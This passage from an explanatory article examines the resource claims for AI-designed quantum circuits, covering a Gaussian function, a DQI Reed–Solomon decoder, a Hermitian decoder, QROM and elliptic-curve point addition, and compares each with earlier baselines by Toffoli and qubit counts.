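Häner and colleagues use a few qubits to label the piece that contains the input. The label selects the coefficients, so one set of multiplications serves all the pieces. A more obvious circuit would evaluate every piece in turn, and the computation would grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Their circuit evaluates a cubic as ((*a*₃*x* + *a*₂)*x* + *a*₁)*x* + *a*₀, multiplying by *x* and adding the next coefficient at each stage. Each stage writes its result into new qubits because the previous value can't be overwritten. More pieces therefore mainly add gates, while a higher degree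 adds both gates and qubits.

Their software chooses each piece by finding the longest interval on which a polynomial of the chosen degree is accurate enough, then repeats the search from the end of that interval. For exp(−*x*²) with an error of 0.00001, one of the resulting circuits has 132 qubits and 10,884 Toffoli gates, for a qubit-Toffoli product of about 1.4 million. The Toffoli count covers computing the answer but not clearing the intermediate values afterward. Clearing them by running the same gates backward would roughly double it.

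A 39-fold gain over this circuit would have to come mostly from using fewer gates. An error of 0.00001 requires about 17 bits after the binary point. Two bits before the point are enough for inputs up to 3.4, beyond which the function is almost 0. A circuit that keeps its input and writes the answer separately therefore needs at least about 36 qubits, even with no scratch space. That is a little over a quarter of 132, so the Toffoli count would have to fall more than tenfold. The split between qubits and gates could be different if the baseline for Claude's Gaussian was a newer circuit or one with a different precision.

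### How the age and purpose of a baseline affect the gain

Häner and colleagues called their 2018 circuits "still quite expensive" and hoped that their estimates would encourage others to reduce the resources that arithmetic requires. They also wanted software that could produce a circuit for any reasonably smooth function, which is a different goal from finding the smallest circuit for one function.

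Parts of the 2018 design are now outdated. Its adder uses 2*n* − 1 Toffoli gates for *n*-bit numbers, or 63 for 32 bits, and an addition controlled by another qubit uses 3*n* + 3, or 99. *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates* (2025) keeps the same general method but replaces the adders and the multiplier. Newer adders clear their carry bits by measurement, which roughly halves the Toffoli count of a plain addition. Because multiplications consist largely of controlled additions, better adders reduce the Toffoli count of the whole circuit.

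If replacing a baseline's old parts halved its Toffoli count, a 32-fold gain would shrink to 16-fold and a 39-fold gain to about 20-fold. The new circuit would be just as good, but less of the gain would come from ideas that were new in 2026.

The baseline for the 290-fold arcsine gain dates from 2018, so newer adders and multipliers would reduce the resources it needs and shrink the gain. But the baseline is also less precise. Kohli and colleagues give its error as about 0.000001, eight times the new circuit's 0.000000125. Matching the new circuit would take about three more bits of precision and increase the resources the baseline needs, so in this respect the comparison understates the gain. A 32-fold gain for the HHL rotation would not be surprising against a similarly old baseline, but it would be a much larger advance against the best parts available in 2025.

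Differences in precision can have a large effect. *Quantum Box-Muller Transform* gives a cost formula for the 2018 method, applied to sines and cosines. For eight cubic pieces and numbers with two bits before the point, the formula gives these costs:

| Bits per number | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,181 | 84 | 267,000 |
| 30 | 6,036 | 124 | 748,000 |
| 40 | 9,791 | 164 | 1,606,000 |

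Doubling the number of bits multiplies the combined resource use by six. In practice the increase would be larger, because using the extra precision also takes more pieces or a higher degree. If a new 20-bit circuit's combined resource use were 39 times lower than a 40-bit baseline's, about a factor of six would come from the shorter numbers and only a factor of 6.5 from better design.

The required precision limits the error in an ordinary answer, while the failure allowance sets how many inputs may have errors above that limit. A baseline may match a new circuit on one but not the other.

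A general arcsine circuit includes the square root because it has to work for inputs from −1 to 1, but a rotation designed for a solver that keeps its inputs below 0.5 does not need it. Comparing the two would credit the new circuit with a saving that Häner and colleagues had already described in 2018.

Earlier designers may also have been minimizing something other than combined cost. Häner and colleagues calculated how many steps a chain of calculations takes with a limited number of registers (groups of qubits that each hold one number). With fewer registers, the circuit has to clear and recompute intermediate values more often. A chain of eight calculations takes 15 steps with 8 registers and 25 with 4.

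A designer who wants the fewest gates would choose 8 registers. If every step takes the same number of gates, the product of registers and steps is 120 for that version and 100 for the slower one with 4 registers, so the slower schedule does better on the combined measure. For a chain of 16 calculations, 6 registers and 51 steps give the best product among the listed schedules. A new design can therefore score a little better than an older one just because its designer knew how it would be scored.

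The larger savings usually require several changes at once. Gu and colleagues attribute recent reductions in circuits of this kind to coordinated changes in the arithmetic, the representation of data and the reversible implementation. In the HHL rotation, for example, directly approximating the angle changes the arithmetic and removes some intermediate values. This changes how many bits the remaining values need and when the circuit can clear them.

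Other groups have found similar room for improvement in numerical circuits. A week after the preprint appeared, *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) announced a public competition with a $150,000 prize pool. One of its three tasks is to compute 1/√*x*, which accounts for most of the computation in some simulations of charged particles in fusion fuel. The organizers, at Google Quantum AI, report that their AI coding agents had already improved significantly on the published baselines. They committed to their best results in advance by publishing digital fingerprints of the files, and will release the solutions when the competition ends.

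The competition also makes gains easier to compare. For each task, the organizers fix the problem size, reference circuit, distribution of test inputs and scoring rule before anyone enters. A competitor can still beat an inefficient reference circuit by a wide margin, but every gain on a task is measured from the same circuit. The released task files partly serve this purpose for Claude's circuits. According to 林, they let readers check each task's inputs, required precision and failure allowance.

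## The decoder for an optimization algorithm

The decoder is part of decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), an optimization algorithm that Stephen Jordan of Google Quantum AI and colleagues introduced in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024). According to Antipov, the earlier circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, and Claude replaced it with another textbook algorithm, Berlekamp–Massey. After further changes, the part of the decoder that had used the most gates needed about a twelfth as many. The decoder is one of the seven tasks for which Gu and colleagues report savings in both gates and qubits.

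### Turning optimization into decoding

Most earlier quantum algorithms for optimization either adjust the settings of a circuit over many runs or use quantum search to speed up a classical method. *Benchmarking Techniques for Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Bollmann and Hess, 2026) describes DQI's main novelty as reducing an optimization problem to a decoding problem.

The leading application is the optimal polynomial intersection problem. Each of many points has a set of allowed values, and the goal is to find a polynomial that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which division works. A small example is arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 3 × 5 = 1.

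*Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with 4,095 points and polynomials with 70 coefficients. Each value is a 12-bit string, and slightly under half of the 4,096 possible strings are allowed at each point. A random polynomial therefore succeeds at about 2,016 points. An ordinary computer can choose a polynomial that succeeds at any 70 points and leave the rest to chance, which gives about 2,051. The best classical method the researchers know would take about 2 × 10²³ attempts to reach the DQI target of 2,393, while DQI should need about 17 runs.

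Anyone can check the answer by evaluating the polynomial at every point, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a quantum computer has outperformed ordinary ones. Its practical value is less clear. Khattar and colleagues call the puzzle "essentially a contrived problem" and acknowledge that someone may find a faster classical method. DQI may also offer no advantage on other problems. *Weighted performance bounds for decoded quantum interferometry with imperfect decoding* (2026) cites a paper by Parekh that, according to its title, found no quantum advantage for MaxCut, a standard problem about dividing a network in two.

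In its original form, DQI has four steps.

1. The circuit prepares a superposition of error patterns. In the example above, each pattern is a list of 4,095 values, at most 35 of which are nonzero.
2. It computes a shorter list of 70 values, called the syndrome, from each pattern.
3. It erases the pattern and keeps the syndrome.
4. A quantum Fourier transform turns the superposition of syndromes into a superposition of candidate polynomials. Interference concentrates the amplitude on those with high scores, as *Decoded Quantum Interferometry Under Noise* (2025) explains, and a measurement then gives one of them.

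Step 3 requires the decoder. If the pattern stayed in memory, it would be entangled with the syndrome and prevent the interference in step 4, just as the uncleared scratch qubit did in the three-qubit example. Running the first two steps backward would erase both the pattern and the syndrome, so the circuit has to work out the pattern from the syndrome alone, for every syndrome in the superposition. A decoder solves the same problem when it repairs a damaged message.

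Storing a whole pattern would take 49,140 qubits. Khattar and colleagues avoid this by creating one value at a time, adding its contribution to the syndrome and then erasing it by measurement. The measurements leave sign flips that depend on the erased values, so the circuit still needs a decoder to recompute those values and undo the flips.

A decoder that can correct more errors also leads to better solutions. For large problems, the expected share of points at which DQI succeeds is

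(√((*ℓ*/*m*)(1 − *p*)) + √((1 − *ℓ*/*m*)*p*))²

where *ℓ* is the number of errors the decoder can correct, *m* is the number of points and *p* is the share of values allowed at each point. With *ℓ* = 0, this is just *p*, or 49.2% in the example, which is no better than guessing. With *ℓ* = 35 it is 58.4%, which gives the target of 2,393. If a decoder could correct 70 errors, the share would rise to 62.2%. The formula is slightly optimistic at this size. An average run would succeed at about 2,360 points, which is why reaching the target takes several runs.

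### How a Reed–Solomon decoder finds errors

The code in this puzzle is a Reed–Solomon code. The sender treats a message as the coefficients of a polynomial and transmits the polynomial's values at many points. For example, the message (2, 3) becomes the polynomial 2 + 3*x*. The second row below gives its values modulo 7 at the points 1 to 6. Two of them change on the way to the receiver.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
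|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Received | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The receiver has only the bottom row. The line 2 + 3*x* matches it at four positions. Any other line can match it at three positions at most, the two wrong values and one of those four, because it meets 2 + 3*x* at most once. So the receiver could recover the message by trying all 49 lines. Larger codes have far too many polynomials to try, so practical decoders use algebra.

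They start with the syndrome. In this example, its first entry is the sum of each received value times its position, and the next three entries use the square, cube and fourth power of the position instead. An undamaged message always gives four zeros, so the syndrome depends only on the errors. Here it is 1, 1, 4, 4.

Because there are two errors, each entry can be calculated from the two before it. Here, each entry is 4 times the one two places earlier. This rule also gives the damaged positions, which are the solutions of *x*² = 4 modulo 7. These are 2 and 5, since 5² = 25 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

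The decoder therefore has to find the rule, test every position against it and calculate the size of each error. The Euclidean and Berlekamp–Massey algorithms are two ways of finding the rule. Khattar and colleagues identify this step as the main computational bottleneck when the decoder has to be reversible.

### Why the Euclidean algorithm is awkward in superposition

Antipov does not name the earlier circuit. The design by Khattar and colleagues fits the description and is the most likely baseline. In a revision dated November 18, 2026, a month after Claude's circuits appeared, the design needs 5.72 million Toffoli gates per run and 1,885 qubits for the puzzle described above. These figures are for the whole DQI algorithm, so they are not directly comparable with counts for a decoder alone.

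Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. Starting with 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18 and gets a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves 0. The answer is the last nonzero remainder, 6. The extended version also records how to build each remainder from the two starting numbers.

The same procedure works for polynomials. To find the rule, the decoder applies the procedure to a fixed power of the variable and the syndrome written as a polynomial. It stops partway through, and the record of how it built the latest remainder contains the rule.

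The number of steps depends on the errors. In the example above, the decoder needs two long divisions. If only one value had changed, it would need one. The divisions can also vary in length, because some leading coefficients may be zero.

The superposition contains many syndromes, and their divisions end at different times. At a given moment, one syndrome may need another subtraction while a second needs an update to the record, so the circuit must include the gates for both.

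Khattar and colleagues handle this with a counter that tracks the stage of the calculation for each syndrome. Every cycle runs the same block of gates, and the counter controls what the block does. For *n* coefficients, the complete Euclidean algorithm can take 6*n* cycles with *n* multiplications each. Decoding takes about half as much work, or 3*n*² multiplications (14,700 for *n* = 70). The controlled swaps and additions that keep the syndromes synchronized add considerably to the work. The whole DQI circuit has 58,215 multiplications with 51 Toffoli gates each. Together they use about 3 million Toffoli gates, only slightly more than half of the circuit's total.

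The same researchers also designed a version that avoids long division and always takes the same number of steps. It needs only about *n*² multiplications, or 4,900, to find the rule. However, it stores the rule as a list of steps, which the decoder has to replay at every position it tests. For 4,095 positions, that would take about 573,000 more multiplications.

The slower version avoids this problem because it writes out the rule's coefficients, so testing a position involves multiplying them by known constants. In the 12-bit number system used here, these multiplications need only controlled-NOT gates and add nothing to the Toffoli count. The researchers therefore chose the slower version for DQI.

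### How Berlekamp–Massey works

The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm reads the syndrome one entry at a time. In each round, it uses a provisional rule to predict the next entry and corrects the rule if the prediction is wrong. For the syndrome 1, 1, 4, 4, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Predicted entry | Actual entry | Rule after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Repeat the previous entry |
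| 2 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Add the previous entry to 3 times the one before it |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | Take 4 times the entry two places back |

In round 4, the rule predicts 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7, but the actual entry is 4. The correction gives the right rule. Each correction adds a multiple of an earlier rule, chosen so that the new rule also fits the entries already read.

The number of rounds always equals the number of entries in the syndrome, regardless of the errors, so a syndrome with 70 entries takes 70 rounds. Each round computes a prediction and a correction using multiplications and additions. If the prediction was right, the correction is zero, but the circuit can perform the same operations anyway, so all the syndromes in the superposition go through the same steps at the same time. The choice of which earlier rule to keep for later corrections still depends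 on the input, but it is much simpler to control than a long division of unknown length.

Antipov attributes the switch to this regularity. The algorithm also writes out the rule's coefficients, so testing the positions still requires no Toffoli gates. It thus combines the fixed schedule of one Euclidean version with the convenient output of the other.

The algorithm dates from the late 1960s, and Khattar and colleagues mention it as an alternative to Euclid's, which their circuits use. The switch therefore required no new decoding theory. Antipov attributes the 12-fold reduction to the switch and the later changes combined, and does not say how much each contributed.

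### Saving memory by allowing rare failures

Claude's decoder sets aside 19 qubits instead of the hundreds that the worst case would need. These qubits have room for one exceptional intermediate value. About one run in 10,000 has to store more than that and fails.

At this rate, Claude's 403 million simulations would include about 40,000 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1%. If exceptional values occur independently, only about 1.4% of runs would have any at this rate.

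This kind of saving has a precedent in circuits for the Euclidean algorithm. As Khattar and colleagues recount, Proos and Zalka noticed that the quotients in its divisions are rarely large, so they gave each quotient only a small register and accepted an occasional error. Khattar and colleagues later removed this source of error by storing the quotient in space that other values had left empty.

Their circuit is therefore large enough to handle every case. If that circuit was the baseline, Claude's decoder had a slightly easier task. A few hundred extra qubits would add substantially to a circuit of about 1,900, so the allowance could account for the entire saving in qubits, and without it the new decoder might have needed more qubits than the old one. The reduction in gates depends less on the allowance because it comes largely from a different way of finding the rule.

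For DQI itself, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should do little harm. Suppose the syndromes on which the decoder fails carry 0.01% of the probability in the superposition. Their combined amplitude then has magnitude 0.01, the square root of 0.0001. However badly the decoder handles them, the probability of any final result changes by at most about 2 percentage points. Hardware errors would be a much bigger problem, since Khattar and colleagues estimate that they would spoil about 22% of runs, raising the expected number of runs from 17 to 22.

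### What a better decoder does for a full run

The full algorithm would improve less than 12-fold, because the decoder must also calculate the errors after it finds the rule. The circuit by Khattar and colleagues does this with a division at each of the 4,095 positions. Each division takes several multiplications, so together the divisions need roughly a million Toffoli gates. If the rest of the circuit shrank 12-fold, the total would fall from 5.72 million Toffoli gates to about 1.4 million, a fourfold reduction.

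The effect on running time could be smaller still. Khattar and colleagues estimate that their algorithm would run on about 800,000 physical qubits, taking 16 minutes per run and about 6 hours for all 22 runs. They base the time on 58,215 multiplications that use Toffoli gates and 687,564 simpler operations, mostly multiplications by constants, that do not. Each simpler operation takes about an eighth as long, but together they account for about 60% of the time. By this estimate, eliminating all the multiplications that use Toffoli gates would cut the running time in that layout by only about 40%.

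## The other four circuits and what each was compared with

One of the circuits is a second decoder, for a family of error-correcting codes called Hermitian codes. Křelina's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a news roundup on the Czech site Lupa.cz, reports that the decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to just under 2,400. Křelina says the Toffoli count also fell sharply but gives no figure.

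The Hermitian decoder is probably a different task from the DQI decoder, which Antipov describes as a Reed–Solomon decoder. The likely baseline for the DQI decoder uses only 1,885 qubits for the entire algorithm. If the two decoders are different tasks, the Hermitian decoder is one of the four that remain after the HHL rotation, the Gaussian, the DQI decoder and elliptic-curve point addition. Gu and colleagues report savings in both qubits and Toffoli gates for all four remaining tasks. Neither Křelina nor 林 names the other three or gives separate results for them.

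### The decoder for Hermitian codes

A Reed–Solomon code evaluates a polynomial at different elements of a finite number system, so it cannot have more positions than the system has elements, which is four for two-bit symbols. A Hermitian code gets more positions from the same symbols by using points (*x*, *y*) on a particular curve.

A two-bit symbol has four possible values, written here as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding two symbols gives a 1 in each bit where they differ, so 2 + 3 = 1. Multiplying by 0 or 1 works as usual, and the other products are 2 × 2 = 3, 2 × 3 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 2. Eight points satisfy the curve's equation, *y*² + *y* = *x*³.

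A message of three symbols (*a*, *b*, *c*) becomes the polynomial *a* + *bx* + *cy*. The message (0, 1, 1) gives *x* + *y*, which has these values:

| Point | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (3,2) | (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A polynomial of this form is zero at no more than three of the points, unless all its coefficients are zero. Any two messages therefore differ in at least five positions, and a decoder can correct any two errors.

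A Hermitian code's advantage in length over a Reed–Solomon code grows with the size of the symbols. Eight-bit symbols allow 256 positions in a Reed–Solomon code and 4,096 in a Hermitian code. The DQI puzzle described earlier needs 12-bit symbols to reach 4,095 positions. Multiplying two eight-bit symbols by the schoolbook method takes 64 Toffoli gates, compared with 144 for 12-bit symbols. DQI is therefore a natural use for a Hermitian decoder, although Křelina does not mention an application.

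Finding the errors is harder, however, than in the Reed–Solomon example, where the solutions of a single equation were exactly the damaged positions. Suppose the errors are at (0,0) and (1,2). The polynomial 2*x* + *y* is zero at both, but it is also zero at (2,3), which is undamaged. A second polynomial, *x*² + *x*, is zero at (0,0), (0,1), (1,2) and (1,3). Only the two damaged points make both polynomials zero, so the decoder has to find both polynomials.

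One way to find such polynomials is to arrange the syndrome in a square table and solve a system of linear equations. A table with 150 rows and 150 columns of eight-bit entries would occupy 180,000 qubits. Decoders for ordinary computers can avoid storing the whole table by using an extension of the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm to polynomials in two variables. Křelina does not say which method the old or new circuit uses, or how large the code is.

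The redesign cut the Hermitian decoder's qubit count about 80-fold. That alone would have reduced the product of qubit count and Toffoli count by about twice as much as for the HHL rotation or the Gaussian. Křelina reports that this product fell between about fourfold and more than 9,100-fold across the eight tasks, but does not say which circuit each figure belongs to. If the Hermitian decoder had the largest reduction, its Toffoli count fell roughly 115-fold.

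The new Hermitian decoder could also run on a much smaller machine. The layout that Khattar and colleagues proposed for their DQI circuit has about 420 physical qubits for each logical qubit. At that ratio, the old decoder would need about 80 million physical qubits and the new one about a million.

### Published circuits and reference designs

A baseline circuit with 190,000 logical qubits is so large that it may never have been meant for a real machine. Researchers sometimes publish the first circuit for a task only to show that the task is possible, or to give a rough upper limit on the resources it needs.

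The available descriptions differ on what the baselines were. Anthropic writes that Claude's designs improve on "the best published circuits", which suggests that every task had a published predecessor. Křelina refers more loosely to known reference designs, which could also include a circuit that the researchers assembled from published parts because nobody had published a complete one.

A baseline of that kind would be a legitimate comparison, but the gain would depend on how much effort went into assembling the baseline. Clearing and recomputing intermediate values, as described earlier, saves many more qubits when the chain of calculations is long. For 1,000 steps that each produce an eight-bit value, keeping every value until the end takes about 2,000 steps and 8,000 qubits.

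Keeping only every 32nd value and recomputing the others takes about 4,000 steps but only about 512 qubits. If every step uses the same number of Toffoli gates, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates is nearly eight times lower than in the simplest circuit. Designers have known this technique for decades, so an eightfold gain over that circuit would not require a new idea.

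For the four tasks here, the question is therefore whether each baseline came from a paper whose authors were trying to save qubits and gates. Křelina's figures do not settle this for the Hermitian decoder. An 80-fold reduction in qubits could come from a much better algorithm, a baseline that kept far more in memory than necessary, or both.

### Loading a table with QROM

Gu and colleagues list quantum read-only memory (QROM), decoders, numerical functions and arithmetic among the subroutines central to many quantum algorithms. The list is about quantum algorithms in general, so QROM was not necessarily one of the eight tasks.

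A QROM loads entries from a table of ordinary data into qubits. The table might hold the coefficients that describe a molecule, or those of the polynomials that approximate a Gaussian. Here is a table with four entries:

| Address | Entry | Entry in binary |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 5 | 101 |
| 01 | 3 | 011 |
| 10 | 6 | 110 |
| 11 | 1 | 001 |

If the address qubits hold 10, the circuit writes 110 to the output qubits. If they hold a superposition of 01 and 10, the result is a superposition of 01 paired with 011 and 10 paired with 110.

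The designer builds the table into the sequence of gates, so it does not occupy any qubits. For each address, the circuit computes a flag that is 1 only if the address qubits hold that address. Controlled-NOT gates then copy the flag to the output bits that should be 1. For address 10, they act on the first two output bits.

Computing the flags requires Toffoli gates, because each flag is an AND of address bits or their opposites. A standard circuit goes through the addresses in order and reuses partial results, so it needs only about one Toffoli gate per entry, or about a million for a table with a million entries. Longer entries add output qubits and controlled-NOT gates, but no Toffoli gates.

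An ordinary memory chip also has circuitry for every entry, but it can read one entry without working through the others. A QROM has to run the gates for every entry because any address might be in the superposition.

Loading several table entries at once can reduce the number of Toffoli gates. The circuit divides the table into rows, uses part of the address to load a whole row, and uses the rest of the address to move the right entry into place. It moves entries with controlled swaps, which exchange two values if a control qubit is 1. Each swap takes one Toffoli gate per bit.

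A table of 1,024 eight-bit entries with four entries in each row has 256 rows. Loading one row takes about 256 Toffoli gates, and bringing the right entry to the front takes three controlled swaps of eight bits each, or 24 more. The table below gives approximate Toffoli and qubit counts for other row lengths. The qubit counts include the address, the loaded row and scratch space, but the Toffoli counts leave out clearing the row afterward.

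| Entries per row | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 27 | 27,600 |
| 2 | 520 | 34 | 17,700 |
| 4 | 280 | 49 | 13,700 |
| 8 | 184 | 80 | 14,700 |
| 16 | 184 | 143 | 26,300 |

Rows of eight and 16 need the fewest Toffoli gates, but rows of four have the lowest combined cost. Beyond a certain row length, the extra swaps cancel out the saving from having fewer rows.

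The algorithm usually has to clear the loaded data after using it. If it clears the data by measurement, a second lookup can repair the resulting sign flips. This lookup needs only one bit per address, recording whether to flip the sign, so long rows take up much less space. For 1,024 addresses, arranging these bits in 32 rows of 32 reduces the repair to about 64 Toffoli gates.

### Moving data instead of repeating arithmetic

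According to Křelina, the gains in Claude's circuits came mainly from new algorithmic structures, not from optimizing individual gates. One of these structures also uses controlled swaps. It routes data with them instead of using conditional arithmetic, in which a control qubit determines whether a calculation takes effect.

Suppose a control qubit determines whether a circuit computes *A* × *B* or *C* × *D*, where all four are 32-bit numbers. A direct translation of the ordinary program contains both multiplications. With the schoolbook method, each takes roughly 2,000 Toffoli gates, for a total of about 4,000.

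The circuit can instead swap *A* with *C* and *B* with *D* when the control qubit selects the second product. It then does one multiplication and swaps the numbers back. The swaps take 128 Toffoli gates in all, so the total is about 2,100, a little over half as many.

The benefit is smaller for simpler operations. Adding either *A* or *B* to a running total takes about 128 Toffoli gates with two controlled additions, compared with about 96 for swapping, adding once and swapping back.

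Křelina also mentions more efficient use of scratch qubits and a way to reconstruct intermediate results without storing the full history of the calculation. He does not say which tasks these changes were for, but the last matches 林's description of the new circuit for elliptic-curve point addition.

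## Elliptic-curve point addition, the task without an outright win

Point addition is the only one of the eight tasks where Claude's circuit does not beat the best earlier designs on both gate count and qubit count. 林 reports that one of the new circuits uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, including all those that clear its scratch qubits, and 935 qubits. Some earlier circuits need fewer qubits and others need fewer gates.

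### Adding points on a curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 3, where all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, this equation has 12 solutions, including (2, 2) and (5, 3). To add two points, one takes the line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve and flips the sign of that point's *y*.

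The line from (2, 2) to (5, 3) rises by 1 over a distance of 3, so its slope is 1/3. Arithmetic modulo 7 has no fractions, but 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so multiplying by 5, the modular inverse of 3, has the same effect as dividing by 3. A line with slope 5 through (2, 2) also passes through (4, 5), because moving two places to the right raises *y* from 2 to 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Flipping the sign of *y* gives −5, which is 2 modulo 7, so the sum is (4, 2).

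A point can also be added to itself, using the tangent to the curve. The table shows the results of adding copies of (2, 2) together.

| Copies of (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 2) | (5, 3) | (4, 2) | (1, 5) | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is the number of copies and the public key is their sum. Someone with the private key 5 would publish (6, 3). Here anyone could find the 5 by looking at the table, but a curve in real use has about 10⁷⁷ points. The owner of a key can compute the public point in a few hundred additions, by doubling repeatedly and adding up the right doublings. Finding the private key from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸, with the best known method for ordinary computers.

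*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists secure web connections, remote logins and Bitcoin among the systems that rely on this difficulty. A large enough error-corrected quantum computer would remove it by running Shor's algorithm, from 1994, which can recover the private key through a long series of point additions in superposition. Replacements for the current methods already exist, and a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, proposes to disallow the current methods after 2035.

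### Why the inverse takes most of the resources

The modular inverse is the most resource-intensive part of a point addition in a reversible circuit, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a public contest to improve these circuits. On an ordinary computer, the inverse accounts for little of the work.

The usual way to find an inverse is a version of Euclid's algorithm. Its path depends on the input, as in the decoder. At each step it may swap two numbers, subtract one from the other or halve one, and it needs a record of which steps it took to run backward and clear its workspace. It must also keep track of the numbers used to build the inverse.

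Earlier designers dealt with this in different ways. Luo and colleagues developed an idea from 2003 in which numbers that shrink during the calculation share qubits with numbers that grow. This takes very little space, but the boundary between the numbers moves depending on the input, so the circuit needs many extra gates to find it. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) splits the work into two stages. The first runs Euclid's algorithm and records its choices, and the second uses that record to do the rest of the arithmetic. This saves gates, but the record takes up several hundred qubits.

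Claude's circuit uses divsteps, an inversion method that Bernstein and Yang published in 2019 for ordinary computers. The method's running time does not depend on the input, which stops an eavesdropper from learning about a secret key by timing the calculation. Gu and colleagues write that divsteps had been impractical for reversible integer arithmetic. The new circuit makes it usable by recovering part of the history of choices from the numbers it still holds, instead of storing all of it. Recovering a choice also takes gates. 林 explains that the circuit therefore recovers the choices that need few gates and stores the others.

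### Three designs compared

The table compares Claude's circuit with the designs by Luo and Schrottenloher, all for 256-bit numbers.

| Design | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | About 69 million | 835 | 57.5 billion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.0 million | 935 | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher, version with fewest gates | 1.9 million | 1,446 | 2.7 billion |

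The gate count for Luo and colleagues comes from the main term of their upper bound for one addition, so it is less exact than the other two.

Antipov reports that Claude's circuit has 17 times fewer gates than the most compact earlier design and 12% more qubits. He does not name that design, but both figures match the circuit by Luo and colleagues. Claude's circuit has about twice as many gates as Schrottenloher's and 35% fewer qubits. Schrottenloher's has the lowest product of gate count and qubit count of the three. The product for Claude's circuit is 39% higher, and for Luo and colleagues' it is 21 times as high.

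The headline of Antipov's article, that Claude cut the cost of breaking cryptography 17-fold, is misleading because the article applies that figure only to the most compact circuit. Four months earlier, Schrottenloher had published a circuit with less than half as many gates as Claude's.

Schrottenloher's advantage depends partly on the curve. His 1.9 million gates are for secp256k1, the curve used by Bitcoin, whose prime is only slightly less than 2²⁵⁶, which makes it easy to compute remainders modulo that prime. His version for any 256-bit prime needs about 2.8 million gates on the same 1,446 qubits. The product of gates and qubits is then 4.1 billion, slightly higher than for Claude's circuit. 林 describes Claude's task as addition over a 256-bit prime field and does not say whether the circuit relies on a special prime. If it works equally well for any prime, it has the lowest product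 of the three circuits when they are compared without that restriction to special primes.

The designs also differ in how often they may fail. The circuit by Luo and colleagues is exact. Schrottenloher estimates that his fails at most about once in 10,000 runs, based on 10,000 random tests without a failure, though by the usual statistical rule those tests are good evidence only for a rate below about 3 in 10,000. The rules for Claude's task allow 20 failures in 100,000 tests, or 1 in 5,000, which is similar to Schrottenloher's standard. Some of the 17-fold gain over Luo and colleagues could come from this looser requirement, but probably not much, since the allowance shortens the main loop by only about a tenth.

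### What it means to extend a trade-off

The best of the three circuits depends on how many logical qubits a machine has available for the addition. With 900 qubits, only the circuit by Luo and colleagues fits. With 1,000, Claude's also fits and needs about a seventeenth as many gates. With 1,500, all three fit, and Schrottenloher's needs the fewest gates.

A circuit extends the trade-off between gates and qubits if no earlier circuit matches or beats it on both counts. Researchers call the set of such circuits the Pareto frontier. A new circuit can join it without having the fewest gates, the fewest qubits or the lowest combined measure of the two.

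The contest described by Long and colleagues shows in more detail which circuits were available before Claude's. Starting in late May 2026, more than 100 people working with AI agents tried to reduce the combined resources needed for point addition on secp256k1, though some looked instead for circuits with very few qubits. These are some of the results.

| Qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
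|---|---|---|
| 825 | 489 million | 404 billion |
| 948 | 54.8 million | 51.9 billion |
| 980 | 28.8 million | 28.3 billion |
| 1,133 | 1.46 million | 1.65 billion |
| 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

Between 980 and 1,133 qubits, the gate count drops by a factor of about 20. The circuits on either side of this gap use different methods of inversion. Long and colleagues suggested that the gap might be due to those methods rather than a fundamental limit, and that an undiscovered design could make the drop more gradual.

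Claude's circuit does roughly that. It uses 45 fewer qubits than the contest's 980-qubit circuit and a seventh as many gates. It also uses fewer qubits than the 948-qubit circuit and about a fourteenth as many gates. Of the circuits mentioned here, it needs the fewest gates for a budget of 935 to 1,132 qubits. Above that range, the contest's circuits are better. Their lowest combined cost is about a third of Claude's.

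Luo and colleagues did not hold the record for fewest qubits when Claude's circuit appeared. Contestants had reached 825 qubits by late July and later reached 813. Claude's circuit has 122 times fewer gates than the 825-qubit circuit and 13% more qubits. This ratio is much larger than 17 only because removing the last few qubits adds so many gates. In the contest, going from 828 qubits to 826 added 31 million gates, several times as many as Claude's whole circuit uses.

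### Differences in counting and testing

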